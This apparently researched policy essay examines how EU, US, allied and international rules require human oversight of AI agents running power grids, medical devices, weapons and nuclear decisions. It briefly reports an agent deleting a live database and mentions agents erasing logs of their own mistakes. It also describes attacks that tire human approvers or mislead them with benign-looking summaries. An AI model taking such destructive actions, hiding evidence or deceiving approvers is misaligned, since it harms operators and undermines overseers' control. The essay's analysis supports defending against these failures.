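Lawmakers amended the definition of a safety component in 2026. In the version reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system that serves only to automate work, improve performance or make a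 service more efficient has no safety function.

The definition of a safety component also covers components whose failure endangers health or safety. An agent that reroutes power to save money could therefore qualify, even with no stated safety function, if its failure might cut off power to a hospital. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, similarly states that systems that only assist users or optimise performance aren't automatically safety components if their failure creates no health or safety risk.

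Gardhouse and colleagues explain that providers first classify their own systems, and that the Act requires outside assessments only in limited circumstances. They cite a 2023 study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The EU hadn't yet adopted the Act at that point, so later changes may have settled some of those cases.

Vendors of general-purpose agents may not know that a customer plans to connect one to a substation. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, draft guidance advises vendors to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, or the stricter duties will apply to them. If a grid company connects the agent to a substation despite the exclusion, the company can count as the provider under the Act. This makes whoever chose the use responsible, but the company may know too little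 about the underlying model to fulfil a provider's duties.

Cyber-defence agents may fall outside the rules. The original Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The vendor of an agent like Le and Stadler's, which resets equipment to shut out an intruder, might rely on this to argue that the rules don't apply, even though a badly timed reset could spill a chemical. The new definition's reference to dangerous failures supports treating such an agent as a safety component, so a court may have to decide.

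None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July delayed them. Duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027. *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products, such as medical devices. Machinery will get separate rules. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations in member states.

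Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendments also clarify a grace period. Under the original Act, the high-risk duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market before the start date until its design changes significantly. A grid company that installs an agent this winter would therefore have no duties under Article 14 for about a year, and possibly much longer.

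### Approving a learning system's changes in advance

An agent that keeps learning while in use may become different from the version that passed its assessment. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns later. For example, if a grid agent wrongly rates a power line as unreliable, it will rarely use that line and so will collect little evidence to correct the rating.

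Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a high-risk system keeps learning, however, changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The protection this gives depends on how precisely the provider describes those changes. A description such as "the agent will adapt to local conditions" could cover almost anything. If the provider instead stated that the agent may revise its demand forecasts but not the maximum temperature of a line, an assessor could test the agent with extreme forecasts. It is also debatable whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn" when it stores notes that affect its later actions.

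US law on medical devices uses a similar idea but gives the regulator a larger role. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan should describe the intended changes, how they will be developed, tested and installed, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes, including automatic ones, without a new application for each. A change outside the plan usually needs a new review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

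People at the FDA therefore decide how far a device may change, but they don't approve each result it produces. They can examine the plan when no patient is waiting, and their decision applies to every later update. Similarly, the company in Utah's prescribing pilot can't change the safety protocol without the state's consent.

A badly written plan could still allow a gradual decline. Suppose a plan allows each update to a cancer-detection program to lower the tumour detection rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. Ten updates could each meet this limit and together lower the rate from 92% to 82%. Comparing each update with the original version as well would prevent this.

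The EU lets providers of high-risk infrastructure systems do their own conformity assessments, whereas FDA staff review a manufacturer's plan. An outside reviewer has less reason than the provider to accept a vague plan, but needs enough expertise to recognise one. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the technical staff and money to oversee agents well. If they are right, it would be much harder to copy the FDA's approach for power grids.

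### Voluntary advice for infrastructure operators

Until the EU's duties begin, operators must rely mostly on voluntary guidance for specific official advice on agents. In the December 2025 guidance on operational technology, CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

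Engineers can put an AI's recommendations through the plant's usual process for approving changes. If the AI changes the control logic directly, the agencies want additional points where a person intervenes. Crossing a safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger the intervention, even if the AI doesn't detect a problem.

One reason the agencies give for limiting AI's control is that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing. Waiting for a person would add more delay, so this is a reason to leave fast actions to an ordinary controller. Consistent with this reading, the agencies also ask operators to consider established technology before AI and to set performance thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI systems.

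The guidance doesn't specify how much unsupervised control is too much, so a company could claim to have limited its AI's control whether the AI runs one pump by itself or a hundred. The guidance also creates no legal duties, although an insurer or a customer could make it part of a contract.

In May 2026, agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, issued stricter advice on agents, mainly those built on language models. Their guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and getting human approval before any high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of a network or deleting critical records.

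An agent can take a dangerous step during an ordinary task, as Replit's agent did when it deleted a live database. The agencies therefore want high-impact actions to require approval even when an agent is restricted to low-risk tasks. They also want any request to delete logs to be held until a person has reviewed it, which would stop an agent from erasing evidence of its own mistakes.

The agencies recommend giving agents that do well more autonomy in stages. They also suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person approve high-stakes actions as well. Approval by other agents is probably a weaker check than approval by a person, especially if the agents are all built on the same model.

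Following this advice strictly would rule out some promising uses. Le and Stadler's agent can decide every 30 seconds whether to reset a computer, and waiting for approval would make it much slower. The agencies accept such drawbacks, putting resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until standards and testing improve. But delay can also be dangerous during a cyberattack.

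### Approval at chosen points

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. Principle 10, on human oversight, says that people can't approve every action as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends that people instead make decisions at points chosen for the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between these points, they can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI to help.

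Under the same principle, developers should build the pauses and use evidence of performance to decide when to relax approvals. Deployers should choose the kinds of oversight that suit their setting. When agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain. This helps prevent each organisation from assuming that another is watching.

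Bengio and colleagues describe a Singaporean governance framework that lists four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. Software can enforce a user's limit fairly easily, and engineers can list many irreversible actions in advance, but the term "high-stakes" gives them much less guidance.

Approval points can also attract attackers. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google DeepMind researchers expect some attacks to tire reviewers with requests or show them summaries that make a harmful action look harmless. A separate principle, on interruptibility, offers some protection. Under it, people should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent, and reverse its actions, using controls the agent can't alter. Unlike many approvals, these controls don't depend on the agent's description of what it is doing.

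The Consensus is not binding and describes itself as "not a policy document". It also leaves self-improving agents as an open problem, because they may change faster than the assessments their autonomy depends on.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

The EU AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Pentagon leaders can change without new legislation. The 2023 version requires these weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

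The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A weapon should complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised defensive systems from this approval, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles, and a senior official can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

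The directive is in one respect stricter than the EU's rule on planned changes. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again to show that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. This is sensible, because even planned changes can have unexpected effects.

The directive doesn't apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, and it mainly covers weapons rather than software that suggests targets to people. Requiring human judgement also wouldn't have provided a recent satellite image of the school in Minab.

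Governments have more clearly reserved nuclear decisions for people. In 2022, the US, Britain and France committed to keeping human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them. Both are political commitments without outside inspection.

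A promise that covers only the final decision would allow a government to replace an officer like Petrov, who judged warnings, with software. The 2022 commitment would probably rule this out, because it also covers actions critical to informing the decision, such as judging a warning.

It is also easier to keep people in charge of nuclear launches than of a power grid's daily operations. Launch decisions are extremely rare, so people can approve each one without creating a queue of thousands of requests or having to weigh delays to routine services against the harm from a mistake.

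### Britain's call for permanent human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office describes plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

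Burnham was particularly concerned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. A grid controller that acts in milliseconds within fixed limits raises a different problem. Permanent human control could mean banning such a controller, or allowing it as long as people set its limits and can withdraw it. Negotiators will have to choose between these meanings if the compact is to guide operators. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law, so the proposal creates no duties for now.

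### Whether people can do what the rules ask

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they wrongly rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. Green thinks these policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for vendors and agencies to avoid accountability.

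Experiments on people who supervise automation largely support the first part of this criticism, though catch rates vary with the task and the reviewer's skill. The second part is harder to test, because researchers can't easily know which algorithms governments would have rejected without a promise of oversight. But Article 14 could plausibly have this effect, since a utility could defend an error-prone agent by pointing out that an engineer can override it, even if the engineer hardly ever notices the errors.

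Green proposes institutional oversight instead. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need democratic approval before going ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this approach promising.

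Regulators could ask for measured catch rates without a new law, since Article 14 already requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". If engineers in a simulator caught 30 of 50 planted faults, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. That would be enough to show that review exceeds the 28% break-even rate from the earlier grid example, at least in the simulator.

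Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make oversight harder still. They may act too quickly for people to follow or reason in ways people don't understand. An emergency stop works only if someone has anticipated when to use it, and reversing an action requires a safe state to return to. System providers may also know too little about the underlying model to help overseers.

These objections apply most strongly to an agent with broad access to email, payments and the internet. An infrastructure operator can often define the dangers and the fallback more clearly. DeepMind's cooling system could return to rule-based control, and a separate program can stop a cyber-defence agent after it has isolated two substations, regardless of why it isolated them. But some actions, such as releasing contaminated water, leave no safe state to return to.

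The regulators' best reply to Green is that their rules require more than having a person watch a screen. Article 26 requires the people overseeing the AI to have competence, training and authority. CISA and its partners want operators to keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage or what they can see for themselves. The May 2026 guidance also calls for limits that the agent can't override.

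This reply is stronger for some measures than for others. Authority is necessary, but it doesn't help someone who sees no reason to intervene. Training can help if it maintains the skills of the job itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, those skills seemed to matter more than experience with agents. The EU has meanwhile weakened its general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, although the separate duty to use competent overseers for high-risk systems remains.

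Built-in limits are the best answer to Green's criticism because they still work when the overseer is tired or misled, but they don't refute it. Rule-makers who rely on limits partly concede that the overseer can't be the main protection, and people still have to choose the limits well.

### Who decides that an action is high-stakes

Under the May 2026 guidance, designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. But approvals delay the operator's work, which gives the operator a reason to classify fewer actions as high-stakes. In the EU, the vendor's description of an infrastructure system's purpose helps determine whether the high-risk rules apply.

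The agencies suggest classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but an action's class can change with conditions. Taking a power line out of service for ten minutes may be routine in mild weather but dangerous during a heatwave, when the neighbouring line is already near its limit. If the agent judges the conditions, it is again helping to decide when it needs approval. A fixed rule, such as requiring approval whenever the grid's spare capacity falls below a set level, would avoid this but would sometimes lead to unnecessary requests.

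A list of dangerous actions can also miss risk that builds up through many small steps, for example when an agent gradually runs its lines hotter. Operators could guard against this by requiring approval when total risk passes a limit and whenever anyone changes the agent's objective or thresholds.

The infrastructure rules also do not specify how much time an approver needs. A company could require approval for every high-impact action and still give one engineer too many requests to examine properly. Regulators could set a maximum workload, or require the company to show that its reviewers still catch planted errors at the end of a shift.

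The people who would lose electricity in a blackout have little say in these decisions. The AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that privately operated critical infrastructure is exempt. An electricity regulator could fill part of this gap by reviewing an operator's list of high-stakes actions before an agent goes into service, much as the FDA reviews a plan for a learning medical device. Residents could then challenge the list before a blackout happened, and the regulator would be accountable for approving it.
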